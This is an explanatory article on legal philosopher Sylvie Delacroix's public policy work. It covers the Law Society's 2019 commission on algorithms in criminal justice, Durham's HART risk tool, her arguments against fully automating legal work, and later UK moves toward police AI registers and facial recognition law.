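# Sylvie Delacroix's public policy work on algorithms in the justice system

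## Delacroix's policy roles and the Law Society inquiry

Sylvie Delacroix is a legal philosopher at King's College London, where she holds the Jeff Price Chair in Digital Law and directs the Centre for Data Futures. She writes about habit, what professionals owe the people who depend on them, and who controls personal data. She has also advised public bodies in Britain and abroad. In 2018 and 2019 she was one of three commissioners on an inquiry into algorithms in the justice system of England and Wales. The Law Society, which represents solicitors there, set up the inquiry as its Technology and the Law Policy Commission, which reported in June 2019. By then, police forces were using software to match faces, map likely crime and score the people they arrested, and outsiders had no reliable way to find out which forces used which tools.

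### Career and policy roles

Delacroix was a reader, the rank below professor, at University College London, where she set up two centres, one for ethics and law and one for the use of virtual environments in the professions. By the time of the inquiry she was professor of law and ethics at the University of Birmingham. She took up her present chair on 1 March 2024, according to King's College London's *Professor Sylvie Delacroix appointed as inaugural Jeff Price Chair in Digital Law* (2024).

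Much of her research is about what weakens people's capacity to question the way things are. Her book *Habitual Ethics?* (2022) examines moral conduct that comes from habit rather than deliberation. In an article on professional responsibility from the same year, she criticises the courts' tendency to explain the vulnerability of a patient or client by the professional's greater knowledge. According to her King's College London staff profile, *Professor Sylvie Delacroix*, she argues that such people may also be struggling to maintain or rebuild their sense of who they are. Her work on data, some of it with Neil Lawrence, led to proposals for data trusts, in which people pool their rights over data and a trustee exercises those rights for them. More recently, she has studied how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, convey uncertainty in conversations that involve moral questions.

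Her main policy roles:

- June 2018 to June 2019: commissioner on the Law Society inquiry.
- Before her move to King's in 2024: member of the Data Trusts Policy group under the UK AI Council, a role that appears in Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *Sylvie Delacroix*.
- By 2024: co-chair of the Data Trusts Initiative, which launched its first pilots in 2022.
- By January 2024: expert for the UK's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.
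- By January 2024: contributor to the Aspen Institute's Council for a Fair Data Future, and to a planned international network for computing and AI under the Swiss foreign ministry and Swiss research institutions.

### How the inquiry worked

The Law Society can publish and lobby, but it cannot make law or require police forces to follow its advice, so the commission's recommendations were not binding. The commission addressed most of them to the government and to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, and some required a change in statute.

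The inquiry began on 14 June 2018. Legal IT Insider's *Law Society commission to review the impact of big data and AI* (2018) sets out its broad question of what framework for big data and algorithms could protect human rights and trust in the justice system. Christina Blacklaws, who was a few weeks from becoming the Law Society's president, chaired the commission. The other two commissioners were Delacroix and Sofia Olhede, professor of statistics at UCL. Sophia Adams Bhatti, the Law Society's director of legal and regulatory policy, created and directed the commission. Andrea Coomber of the law reform organisation JUSTICE, Sir William Blair of Queen Mary University of London and the *Financial Times* journalist Madhumita Murgia joined as guest commissioners. Michael Veale, a researcher at UCL and the Alan Turing Institute, was the report's lead author.

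At the launch, Blacklaws announced three public evidence sessions and a provisional reporting date of February 2019, the Law Gazette reported. The commission scheduled the first session for 25 July 2018 and the second, on the making, sale and likely future of these systems, for 12 November. It eventually held four sessions and published its report on 4 June 2019. Outside the sessions, it interviewed over 75 experts and read over 82 submissions, according to *Algorithms in the Criminal Justice System* (Veale, 2019).

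The contributors had very different stakes in the outcome. They included officers from Durham, Hampshire and South Wales, the campaign groups Liberty and Big Brother Watch, the technology company NEC, the courts service, barristers and academics. Veale was also listed as a contributor. According to the Law Gazette, one witness told the commission that existing regulators should enforce any ethical framework and that a new AI regulator would add little. The commission had no power to compel anyone to give evidence, and it complained that its knowledge of which systems were in use depended on who chose to give evidence or brief the press, on freedom of information requests, and on luck. Its survey of systems is therefore partial, which the commission treated as a finding.

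The scope also narrowed. The inquiry was planned to cover the whole justice system, including legal practice, but its report concentrates on criminal justice. Veale says this was because the whole subject was too big, and because criminal decisions affect individuals so heavily that the quality of the process matters more there than almost anywhere else. Adams Bhatti had given a more practical reason in Thomson Reuters' *Examining the role of AI in the courts* (2018), saying that a great deal of research on criminal justice was under way and nobody had properly worked through its implications.

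That choice left out most civil, family and employment disputes, and nearly all discussion of online courts, at a time when the courts service was rebuilding itself around technology. On launch day, Delacroix had said in an interview for Legal Futures' *Ethical risks of using algorithms in justice system under spotlight* that she was particularly concerned about divorce and employment law, where an app might miss a vulnerable person whom a human adviser would notice. Her views on those subjects are found only in her own articles and interviews.

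### What the commission meant by an algorithmic system

Computer scientists usually define an algorithm as a procedure that turns input values into output values. The commission thought this definition left out the algorithm's purpose, so it started from the problem someone wants to solve. The input might be years of crime records and the desired output a patrol schedule, or the input might be a photograph and the desired output a name. An algorithmic system is software that uses the input to produce the desired output.

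People write the rules for simpler systems by hand, as in a flowchart, and a patient reader can trace any result back to an instruction. Machine learning systems instead derive a link between inputs and outputs from past data, and they are usually not designed so that a human can follow that link. In supervised learning, a type of machine learning, each past case has a label, such as whether the person went on to commit a serious offence, and the program looks for patterns that will hold for new cases.

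The commission examined both sorts, including fairly crude tools such as the Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix, a database for identifying likely gang members. The force said it filled in the database by hand.

### Durham's Harm Assessment Risk Tool

The best-known machine learning system in the report is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which Durham Constabulary and the University of Cambridge built in 2015 and 2016. It grew out of Checkpoint, a four-month programme that Durham police offered to some people they had arrested for minor to moderate offences, as an alternative to prosecution. The programme included help for problems such as drug dependency. Police had six months to bring a charge, so they could still charge participants throughout the programme. Fewer than 5% of them failed it.

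Checkpoint was meant for people at moderate risk of reoffending, because places would be wasted on people at low risk, and offering places to people at high risk would endanger the public. Custody officers, who deal with suspects after arrest, found it hard to identify people at moderate risk, and HART was supposed to help them.

The developers trained the model on about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012. Most of its 34 predictors concerned the person's criminal history, but others included postcodes and Mosaic, a commercial classification of households from the data broker Experian. The model was a random forest, a large collection of flowchart-like decision trees, each built from a slightly different sample of the data. Each tree classifies a new case as low, moderate or high risk, and the most common classification becomes the forecast. A high-risk forecast meant that the person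 was likely to commit a serious offence, such as murder, robbery or a sexual crime, within two years. Suspects with a moderate forecast were eligible for Checkpoint, but those with a high forecast were not.

Officially, the forecast was only advice. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, argue that it could not be more than that, because the model used only data from Durham's own systems and officers would often have other information. Two of the paper's four authors came from Durham Constabulary and Cambridge. Michael Barton, Durham's chief constable, told the commission that custody officers were risk-averse and tended to rate people as more dangerous than the data might justify, which is a reason to give them a tool. He also said that officers may lack the confidence and knowledge to question an algorithm's recommendation, in which case the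 forecast can end up determining the decision.

The early figures in Oswald and colleagues don't fit either remark well. Durham had officers record their own forecast whenever they used HART. They chose moderate in 61.4% of cases and tended to avoid both high and low forecasts, which looks more like hedging than exaggerating danger. They agreed with the model only 55.5% of the time, so they were not simply copying it. The figures don't show whose forecast prevailed when the two differed.

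HART was not especially accurate either. On just under 15,000 custody events from 2013, which the developers had kept out of the training data, it was right 62.8% of the time. It correctly classified 52.7% of the people who went on to a high-risk outcome. Thompson's (2022) *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* reports that in a later comparison on people taken into custody in 2016 and 2017, HART scored 53.8% and the officers 52.2%. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* likens HART's 53.8% to a coin toss. That is a little unfair, since blind guessing among three categories would be right about a third of the time. Still, a lead of 1.6 percentage points over the officers is small. Geoffrey Barnes, the Cambridge researcher who oversaw the study, put more weight on the model's consistency, since it applied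 the same rules to everyone while each officer had their own.

The choice of data drew the sharpest criticism. Mosaic sorted households into types with names such as "Asian Heritage", and postcodes can act as proxies for ethnicity or poverty even when neither is an input. According to the Law Gazette, Durham said it had stopped using Mosaic by the time the commission reported.

Durham says it stopped using HART in September 2020 because constantly refreshing the model to meet ethical and legal requirements took too many resources. Fair Trials, citing a freedom of information response, says Durham used it from 2016 to 2021, making 22,265 assessments of 12,200 people. More than half the assessments were moderate risk and 3,292 were high risk. Durham had not released figures on how many of these people it then charged or sent to Checkpoint, so the scores' effect on decisions remains unknown.

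### Four kinds of danger

HART is a useful example for understanding the commission's general account of what can go wrong. The commission took three categories of concern from the legal scholar Margot Kaminski (instrumental, dignitary and justificatory) and added a fourth, systemic.

Instrumental concerns are about consequences, including those of error and misuse. Police data record arrests and convictions, which are only a proxy for crime. If a force has patrolled one district more heavily than others, that district will look more criminal in the data. A force guided by a model built on that data will send more officers there, and their arrests will seem to confirm the forecast.

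Dignitary concerns are about respect for the person, and better accuracy does not remove them. A machine learning system looks for past cases similar to the present one. A suspect rated as high risk may lose the chance of rehabilitation because of what other people with similar records went on to do, with no opportunity to explain how their case differs.

A suspect may also want a justification for the decision, to know whether it was lawful and reasonable. Vendors often keep their software secret, and publishing it may not help much. HART contained over 4.2 million decision points, and Oswald and colleagues concede that making sense of them would take a huge amount of time and effort.

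The systemic category covers changes to the whole justice system that nobody would notice by checking one tool at a time. The commission's main example was that forecasts of success in court could keep weak cases away from judges and so slow the development of case law. The report quotes this argument from an article Delacroix published in 2018.

### How far the report speaks for Delacroix

Delacroix put her name to the whole report as a commissioner, so it is fair to say that she endorsed its recommendations. Three commissioners, a director, a lead author and a project team all contributed to the report, and it does not show who argued for what or whether she proposed any particular recommendation.

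Her own ideas are identifiable in a few places, most clearly in the passage on case law. Veale also cites her 2018 article for the warning that uncritical reliance on data-intensive technology could change the justice system beyond recognition. Another passage, clearly linked to her research on habit, draws on a chapter she wrote with Veale and on a paper of her own. It suggests that police officers steered by software may get less practice at reflecting on what they do, and so fail to develop the "moral muscle" that a fair system needs.

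Delacroix's interviews also help distinguish her views from the commission's. On launch day she told Legal Futures that technical explanations such as source code sometimes do not help the public much, and she suggested asking designers to document how they design their systems. The commission later called for explanations of how systems work and for a public register with standard facts about each one. She had clearly argued for something close to this beforehand, but that does not mean she wrote the commission's wording. Any point she has not made under her own name is attributable to the commission.

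## Her arguments about automating legal work

Delacroix was arguing about the automation of legal work before she became a commissioner. In 2017 she spoke at a Law Society event on ethics and bias in algorithms, held during London Tech Week. In the short version of her talk, The Law Society's *Ask an AI*, she compared lawyers with mountain guides. Both know things their clients don't, and a climber's life may depend on the guide. She argued that if only results matter, there is no reason to treat the two occupations differently, and software could replace either once it was good enough. She thought more than results mattered in the lawyer's case, and developed that argument in *Computer systems fit for the legal profession?* (2018), the article the commission later quoted.

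### The Susskinds' case for automation

The article is a reply to *The Future of the Professions* (2015) by Richard and Daniel Susskind. Richard Susskind has advised successive Lord Chief Justices on technology and has a good record as a forecaster. In 1996 he predicted that lawyers would email their clients and do their research online, which some people thought outrageous at the time. Lord Hodge (2019), a Supreme Court judge, called him "rather prescient".

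The Susskinds start from a bargain in which society gives the professions status and a monopoly over certain work, and should get affordable, good and accountable services in return. They think the professions have failed to keep their side, because most people and organisations can't afford a first-rate professional, the help they do get is rarely excellent, and they often can't judge its quality. The Susskinds conclude that if software can spread the same expertise far more widely and cheaply, society should use it.

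This is a strong argument because, without software, many people would get no legal help at all. In *The Age of Reform*, a lecture he gave as Lord Chief Justice, Burnett (2018) acknowledged that many people with proper claims never bring them, often because it is too difficult or costly. He also gave the example of a new online form for uncontested divorces. Courts had been sending back 40% of paper applications because people had filled them in wrongly. The online form, which doesn't let applicants move on until they have completed each stage, cut the rejection rate to 0.5% and the time needed from about an hour to 25 minutes.

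The Susskinds also consider the objection that the market, or a machine, would erode the moral character of professionals. They reply that clients mainly need a reliable outcome and can do without an altruistic adviser. They would accept automation even if it made professional work less moral, because the services are so important and so many people go without them.

### Vulnerability and moral equality

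Delacroix accepts much of this criticism, and she isn't trying to protect lawyers' jobs. She told Thomson Reuters in late 2018 that many areas of law would probably need fewer lawyers. But she disagrees with the Susskinds about what a profession is. They describe the professions as society's solution to the problem that nobody can know everything. She points out that hairdressers and carpenters help solve that problem too, so the description leaves out whatever is special about lawyers and doctors.

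She argues that it leaves out a particular kind of vulnerability. Someone accused of murder may find that everyone now sees them only as a murderer, and may struggle to feel that they have any say in who they are. Divorce or sudden poverty can also leave people unsure how to go on as the person they were. A lawyer can help a client in that state regain some control, or can make things worse by treating them like a child or an object. The mountain guide is responsible for the client's life but has no comparable influence over the client's sense of self.

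Delacroix then draws on the philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni, who argues that exploiting this vulnerability in a way that damages someone's sense of self is a form of social cruelty. She says it differs only in degree from slavery or torture. It is an attack on moral equality, the equal worth that people have whatever their status or traits. Her premise is that the way the professions work will strengthen or weaken moral equality, whether or not they intend this. She doesn't assume that they are committed to it.

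The Susskinds describe a trade-off between access to expertise and a rather vague "moral character". If Delacroix is right, they are actually giving up one kind of equality to get more of another. She follows the philosopher Bernard Williams in refusing to abandon either kind. She thinks designers can avoid the choice by aiming for augmentation, meaning systems that help lawyers do their job better instead of replacing them. She therefore starts from a presumption in favour of augmentation, under which a fully automated service is not justified just by being cheaper, better and more accountable.

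The argument is weakest for people without a lawyer. Someone who loses their home because they couldn't enforce a right has also been treated as if they counted for less, and a better-equipped lawyer doesn't help them if they can't afford one. Augmentation might lower fees, but Delacroix doesn't estimate by how much, or how many more people it would reach. She also concedes that there is little evidence that professionals are becoming more ethically aware. Some clients might get more patience from software than from a hurried solicitor.

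### Where she would allow automation

In her 2017 talk, Delacroix wanted to draw a line between occupations that software may replace and those it should not. By 2018 she was distinguishing between tasks within legal work. She sees little harm in automating challenges to parking fines, or administrative work such as case management, provided the system is transparent and accountable and protects privacy.

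Delacroix told Legal Futures that people had talked about building a divorce app like the one for parking tickets, and objected that a fine and the loss of a child are "altogether different matters". The online form that Burnett praised is compatible with her view, since it handles paperwork in uncontested divorces. It does show that much of even a sensitive subject may be safe to automate. The hard part is spotting the vulnerable people an app would miss, since a divorce in which one spouse is afraid to object would also be recorded as uncontested.

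Her third example is an app that a former student of hers built in Canada to help dismissed workers claim compensation. She thought such an app could be fantastic for people who would otherwise never learn what they were legally owed. But people who lose a job may need more than money, so she wanted the app to act as triage, referring users to an employment lawyer and perhaps to social or psychological support. In the interview, she said she would want them to see a human first. That stricter version could bring back the expense and delay the app was meant to remove, so the referral system in her article looks like the better proposal.

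Keeping a lawyer in charge does not solve everything either, because people tend to defer to machines. Delacroix cites a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which volunteers did a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. When the computer missed something, those volunteers did worse than the ones working without it. She suspects the temptation to defer is stronger in law, because lawyers have to decide which facts and values matter before there is anything to calculate, and many would be glad to hand over that uncomfortable responsibility.

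She proposes making the software more demanding, for example by requiring professionals to keep giving input and checking what the system has learned. In *Taking Turing by surprise?* (2018), she also suggests provocative scenarios, or short videos that make a professional see a problem from someone else's position. She reports no trial of these ideas with lawyers.

### Predicting cases and changing the law

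Delacroix's article discusses several systems that predict what courts will decide. One was right 79% of the time about whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. Another, tested on nearly two centuries of US Supreme Court cases, was right 70.2% of the time about whether the court would reverse the decision before it. The European figure probably overstates how accurate the system would be in practice, because it used text from published cases, which a lawyer advising a client beforehand would not have. Essex Court Chambers' *Digital Justice and the Use of Algorithms to Predict Outcomes* (2018) adds that such a model does not analyse the law or apply legal rules.

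Delacroix worries that tools for predicting case outcomes could keep judges from developing the law. A legal argument may fail in several cases before it succeeds, and those failures can be useful, since each may prompt a dissenting judgment or criticism from other lawyers. A prediction tool will tend to give the early claims poor odds. If lawyers then advise their clients to drop them, the failures never accumulate and the law doesn't change.

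As an invented example, suppose 30 people have claims that would each overturn the same unfair rule, and each claim independently has a 5% chance of success. The chance that they all fail is 0.95^30, or about 21%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 79%. A tool that predicts a 5% chance for each person is accurate, but if it deters all 30, the chance of changing the rule falls to zero. If ten go ahead anyway, the chance is about 40%. Real claims aren't independent. A court that has rejected one has a reason to reject the next, though on Delacroix's account a run of defeats can eventually improve the odds.

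In the passage that Veale quotes in the commission's report, Delacroix says that developers could also build tools to predict whether a case will help the law to evolve, but would have little commercial incentive to do so. The report also repeats the article's warning that technology could change justice beyond recognition, which Delacroix is quoting from the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt.

An obvious objection is that lawyers have always predicted outcomes. According to Legal Futures' *Lord Chief Justice looks ahead to AI predicting case outcomes*, Lord Thomas, Burnett's predecessor, expected AI to do this better than the most experienced QCs, which implies that QCs already do it. Human forecasts can also be good. Delacroix mentions a study in which pooled human predictions of Supreme Court decisions were right 80.8% of the time. If 30 lawyers would each have told their client that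 the odds were 5%, the same forecast from software changes nothing.

Prediction tools might reduce the variety of legal advice. Thirty lawyers will disagree about a case, and a few will be optimistic enough to sue. If they all used the same tool, it would give everyone the same answer. This seems to be the best version of Delacroix's argument, but it depends on how widely lawyers use such tools and how much they trust them. She gives no figures on claims that people dropped because of a prediction.

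Some litigants also accept poor odds. A trade union or campaign group may bring a test case because a win would help thousands of people, or because a defeat would show Parliament that the law needs changing. As the invented example shows, a few determined litigants can preserve much of the chance that the law will change. But they are likely to choose causes that already have organised support, so an obscure rule that harms scattered individuals could still go unchallenged.

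The argument applies less well to criminal justice, the subject of the commission's report, because defendants don't choose whether to be taken to court. A forecast of the outcome could still influence whether they plead guilty or appeal, and whether prosecutors bring a difficult charge. Veale allows for this by referring to systems that prevent difficult cases or "dispose of them in other ways", but the passage he quotes is about clients deciding whether to go to court.

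A week before the inquiry began, Burnett called accurate computer prediction one of the most exciting developments of the age. He expected it to encourage settlements and eventually reduce the proportion of disputes that need a final hearing, which is close to what Delacroix feared. He thought that was a long way off, though, and did not believe algorithms would replace judges. An early settlement is often good for the people in a dispute, but Delacroix is concerned about the harm to others who might have relied on the judgment that the court never gave. That harm could also arise when strong cases settle, which her argument about weak cases doesn't cover.

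The barrister Jacob Turner gave the commission a more direct answer. He said that laws on voting and marriage changed when society's morals changed, and that the same democratic processes can update the rules for AI, with experts tracking new law and adjusting the technology. This is a good reply to the fear that software will keep applying old values. It is less helpful on case law, because experts can only update a system with a new precedent after somebody has gone to court and won it.

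### Police officers and "moral muscle"

The commission's suggestion that software could weaken police officers' "moral muscle" comes from a different part of Delacroix's work. She had warned of "atrophied moral muscles" in her 2017 talk, and the Turing paper explains the theory behind the phrase. She defines a habit as a pattern so familiar that becoming aware of it again takes effort. People couldn't function without habits, but habits also stop them noticing things, and they often need a surprise to make them reconsider what they think is right. A system that settles moral questions for its users gives them fewer such surprises. She calls this a moral holiday, a term she borrows from William James, and fears that if it lasted long enough, users would be unable to go back to making moral judgments themselves.

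In *Smart Technologies and Our Sense of Self* (2019), a chapter the commission's report cites alongside this paper, Delacroix and Veale apply a similar idea to personal profiling. If a device detects that someone is getting angry and removes the cause, the moment passes more smoothly, but the person loses a chance to learn from the conflict between their anger and, for example, the parent they want to be. The commission said only that software might have such an effect on police officers. That is about as much as the sources support, since the Turing paper is a philosophical argument and includes no study of officers.

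Her own material also raises a difficulty. To show how easily people stop paying attention, she quotes G. K. Chesterton on judges, detectives and policemen, who no longer see the prisoner because "they have got used to it", but these officials stopped paying attention without any software. In *Habitual Ethics?*, Delacroix accepts that legal systems carry a moral risk similar to that of algorithms, because both simplify people's practical reasoning. The fair comparison is therefore between software and an officer who follows force policy and old routines, and a well-designed program might disturb those routines.

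Durham's experience is mildly encouraging, since its custody officers often disagreed with HART. Having them record their own forecasts is close to the regular input from users that Delacroix recommends. The early figures do not show how ten years with such a tool would affect officers' judgment, which is what the muscle metaphor is about.

### Expressing doubt and losing skills

Large language models raised a new version of the problem for Delacroix, because they answer almost any question fluently. In spring 2025 she gave a talk at Dartmouth College on these models, habit and moral change. In *Beyond Quantification* (2025), Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues argued that attaching a probability to each answer, the usual way to show an AI system's limits more honestly, misses much of what professionals are unsure about.

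A doctor can make good use of an estimate that an infection is 70% likely to be bacterial. That uncertainty is epistemic, meaning more information could reduce it. But a patient may keep coming back with vague, changing complaints that might point to domestic abuse. The doctor has to decide whether to ask about it and what to write in the records, when either could put the patient in danger. Part of this uncertainty is what the paper calls hermeneutic, meaning people can reasonably interpret the same situation in different ways and another test won't settle it. The paper suggests that the system could flag that the pattern of visits warrants attention to family dynamics as well as symptoms, and that the patient may need more time to talk.

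The paper argues that the profession itself should choose such wording, through a process called participatory refinement. In medicine, doctors, ethicists and patient advocates would agree on when and how a system should raise a concern, then revise the rules as they learned from using them. This goes beyond letting each doctor adjust the settings, because the group would work out together which kinds of doubt call for human judgment.

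The paper's worked examples come from medicine and teaching, but the idea also suits law. For the invented claims with a 5% chance of success, a tool could also show the client that several judges had recently criticised the rule and that a new case would test it. The client might still give up, but would know that the odds were low because of an old precedent, not because the argument was hopeless. This would partly address Delacroix's worry about case law.

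The paper acknowledges that its proposal calls for long discussions about how AI should express doubt, while organisations usually buy AI to save time. The Susskinds would probably object that lawyers who decide when software should sound unsure have a financial interest in its telling people to consult a lawyer. Clients would therefore need a real say in the process. The paper reports no trial, and it is still unclear whether better wording changes what professionals do or whether they skim past it.

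Delacroix later put the danger more starkly in King's College London's *AI and the legal profession*, where she says that lawyers should ask what they risk unlearning. She means the skill of recognising that a question has no settled answer yet and keeping it open long enough to think. She thinks explainable AI would not protect this skill, because every lawyer might understand every output while the profession as a whole gradually stopped contesting and refining ideas. She advises lawyers to treat outputs as interpretations to question, and to make sure junior lawyers keep challenging machine-drafted documents. In the same article, her colleague Christoph Kletzer is more relaxed about the change. He expects lawyers to become editors and managers of machines, and tells them to learn to "assess and price uncertainty", the part of the job that Delacroix thinks numbers capture least well.

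She cites no studies for the warning. The flight experiment in her 2018 article is related evidence, but it measured mistakes people made while using a faulty aid, and she noted that such trials may not reflect real working conditions. Deskilling means that people get worse at the work itself, which would show up when they work without the aid. Researchers could test for it by having some junior lawyers draft with AI for a year and others without it, then asking both groups to find the flaws in a contract unaided. The collective loss that worries her most would be harder to detect. Researchers would have to track a whole field of law for years to see whether lawyers were still challenging standard clauses and proposing new readings of statutes. She has not yet tested her claim in either way.

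## What the commission recommended and what followed

The commission wanted to change both the law and the way public bodies buy and run software. It made 30 detailed recommendations in six groups, which Veale lists at the start of the report:

- Oversight (seven): a national register; secure access to working systems for researchers and journalists; a code of practice from the Information Commissioner; enough money for the Commissioner to inspect systems without waiting for complaints; legal independence for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body; complaints by civil society groups on behalf of many people; and automatic review of any future law that requires or encourages algorithmic systems.
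- Data protection (seven): a legal test for meaningful human involvement; a right to information about a system's logic; an explicit ban on discriminatory profiling; recognition that a decision can be significant because of its effect on a group; public versions of impact assessments; and guidance on logging and on partnerships with companies.
- Equality and information law (three): compulsory, published equality assessments before a public body uses a system; a duty to consider socioeconomic inequality; and guidance on how freedom of information law applies to software.
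- Procurement (five): no outsourcing of value-laden choices; a binding procurement code; a review of human rights requirements in design; and explanation facilities for single decisions and for whole systems.
- Lawfulness (four): a published legal basis for facial recognition; limits on the image databases behind it; a stronger Biometrics Commissioner; and a working group on searches of seized phones.
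- Expertise (four): legal duties to review risk scoring in sentencing and offender management; joint research with universities; training; and public-sector skill in digital forensics.

The commission treated the register as the starting point, since nobody can scrutinise a system without knowing that it exists.

### A national register

In 2016 researchers asked every UK police force whether it used algorithms to analyse intelligence, and 14% said yes. Liberty sent 90 freedom of information requests to forces in 2018 and got 14 positive answers. The results of such surveys depend on how each force understands the question, because one force may call a tool predictive when another would call it a spreadsheet.

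The commission's register would have covered the whole criminal justice system, including crime-mapping tools that use no personal data and so may fall outside data protection law. Each entry would have described an algorithmic system in a standard format, with any audits for transparency and discrimination, the operating procedures, and the data used for training and testing.

Avon and Somerset Police show why the level of detail in a register matters. By 2019 the force had built predictive models and was viewing the results in a program called Qlik Sense, but it had published nothing about the variables or any evaluation. Seven years later, according to Statewatch's *England and Wales*, the force described Qlik Sense as mainly a way to visualise demand and trends. Probable Futures, an academic project that maps AI in criminal justice, lists it as a tool for predicting who will offend or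 become a victim. A register might settle that disagreement if it described the inputs, outputs and tests, but not if it gave only names and short descriptions.

The commission accepted that openness could help people cheat, which is the usual objection to it, but thought people often overstated this risk compared with the harm from secrecy, such as lost trust in fair procedure. It did not measure the risk or the harm. Sir Brian Leveson, a senior judge, gave a House of Lords committee an example of the objection. An expert had recovered messages from a wiped phone but refused to explain how, because the method was commercially confidential and the expert feared that criminals would learn to defeat it.

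Its answer works well for HART, because a suspect can't rewrite a criminal record after an arrest. It works less well for a nightly patrol map, since a burglar could avoid the marked streets. However, a register can describe how the software makes the map without publishing the map itself. For more sensitive details, the commission proposed the secure access facility. Leveson's example is harder, because the defence may need the same information that would help the next suspect.

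In its March 2022 report *Technology Rules?*, the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee also called for a register. The government already had a voluntary template for public bodies to describe their algorithms. The committee wanted to make it compulsory and extend it to all advanced algorithms used in applying the law that could affect individuals, directly or indirectly. The government later required central departments, but not police forces, to complete the template. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the commission had suggested should lead the register, never gained legal independence and became a unit inside a government department.

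The government now plans a narrower register. On 10 June 2026 it launched PoliceAI, a national centre that tests AI tools and helps police forces adopt them. The launch announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, included plans for a public registry of police tools, with a first version due by the autumn. In early December it was still unclear whether that version had appeared.

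The Home Office gave more detail in a factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). Each entry will cover what a tool does, why the police use it, its risks, how the force reduces them and how it checked that the tool was reliable. The factsheet contains no commitment to list training data. The Home Office expects the disclosure rules to follow the exemptions in freedom of information law, so forces could withhold information to protect investigations, commercial interests or national security, as Statewatch points out. The Home Office "expects" every chief constable to take part and says it will act if they don't, which is weaker than the legal duty the Lords committee wanted.

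Even a complete police registry would leave out courts, prisons and probation. Probable Futures found at least 27 AI tools in active use across policing, prosecution, prisons and probation, and another 27 that agencies had tried. Some of the missing tools may appear in the central government collection, but a defence lawyer would have to search two lists with different rules.

Neither PoliceAI document mentions the commission. The registry resembles the commission's proposal, but others, including the Lords committee, have asked for the same thing. *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing*, in Police Professional, reports that Probable Futures has too. The resemblance is therefore not evidence that the commission influenced the registry.

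### A legal basis for facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist, and a member of staff checks each possible match. When the commission reported, three police forces had tried it in public places. The Home Office said data protection law, a code for surveillance cameras and general human rights principles regulated the trials. None of these dealt specifically with facial recognition.

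The police also had about 12.5 million searchable face images in a national database, including pictures of people they had never charged. In 2012 the High Court had ruled that the policy for keeping custody photographs was unlawful and given the police months to revise it. In 2017 the government let people without convictions ask for deletion, but this was unlikely to clear a database of that size because each person had to know about the option and apply. After a year, Veale reports, 67 people had applied and 34 had succeeded.

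Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 allows police to use biometric data to identify someone without their consent only where this is strictly necessary. The commission doubted that large-scale facial recognition could meet that test. At South Wales Police's first major deployment, around a Champions League match, the system produced 2,632 matches, of which 3% were correct, and the operation led to one arrest. A newer algorithm later got between 14% and 46% of matches right. These percentages are shares of the matches, so they don't show how likely the system was to misidentify any one passer-by.

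The commission recommended that the police declare the legal basis of every algorithmic system in advance and publish their assessment for facial recognition. One objection is that technology changes too fast for specific laws. The commission replied that existing law already applied to these systems, and that Parliament could decide how permissive the law should be. Automatic reviews could then identify outdated rules.

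Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident supported by Liberty, challenged South Wales Police over two uses of facial recognition near him, and won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020. The judges found that the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, and that its data protection impact assessment was therefore flawed. The force had also breached its equality duty, because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The commission had suggested a year earlier that failing to check for such bias might breach that duty.

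But the Court of Appeal did not rule that the police needed a new Act of Parliament, and it rejected Bridges's argument that the two deployments were disproportionate. Forces could fix the main defect by writing tighter policies, and they carried on using facial recognition. The judgment supported the commission's demand for clear rules but left the police to write many of them.

That may now change, because the government promised a specific law in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November. The document described the existing requirements as a "vast patchwork". Police would be able to use facial recognition only when intelligence suggested that wanted people might be in the area. Independent testers would have to check the technology for bias by age, gender and race. A legal code would set standards for all forces, and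 a new watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules.

The new rules would extend beyond the police to other public bodies, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). The watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies. The commission had wanted to strengthen the Biometrics Commissioner, and this would meet that aim in a different way.

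William Webster, who now holds the combined post of Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but found it short on detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, which safeguards will be in the Act and which in the code, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. The second question matters because a government can usually change a code more easily than an Act. On 17 November he was still waiting for the government to introduce the Police Reform Bill, which is due to contain the new law.

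Meanwhile the police are expanding their use of the technology. The Home Office is paying to triple the number of facial recognition vans. It cites a six-month pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon that led to 173 arrests. The Metropolitan Police reported 10.5% less crime there than the year before. The arrests are a benefit, but a comparison with the previous year can't show that the cameras caused the fall in crime.

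The plan is also narrower than the commission's recommendation, which covered every algorithmic system in criminal justice. West Yorkshire Police use a tool called Corvus IOM Case to score how likely people are to reoffend. A law on biometrics and "similar technologies" may not cover this kind of scoring, though Webster expects Parliament to be able to add technologies later.

### When a human check counts

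In 2019, Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 banned solely automated decisions by the police unless another law required or authorised them. When the police made such a decision, they had to notify the person in writing, and the person had a month to ask for a new one.

The law's weak point was the word "solely", because police software rarely acts by itself. If a program flags someone and an officer stops them, a human has carried out the decision, even if the officer had no other reason to act. The law did not specify how much the human had to contribute. European regulators had said that the person checking a decision must have the authority and competence to change it and should consider all the relevant data, but the UK government declined to write this into the 2018 Act. The commission wanted Parliament to specify what kind of human input would count.

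A rule that only requires a human to be present doesn't distinguish between careful and cursory use of a tool like HART. One custody officer might make a forecast before seeing the software's, consider what happened at the arrest, and be free to depart from the score. Another might have 40 scores to approve before the end of a shift and click through them.

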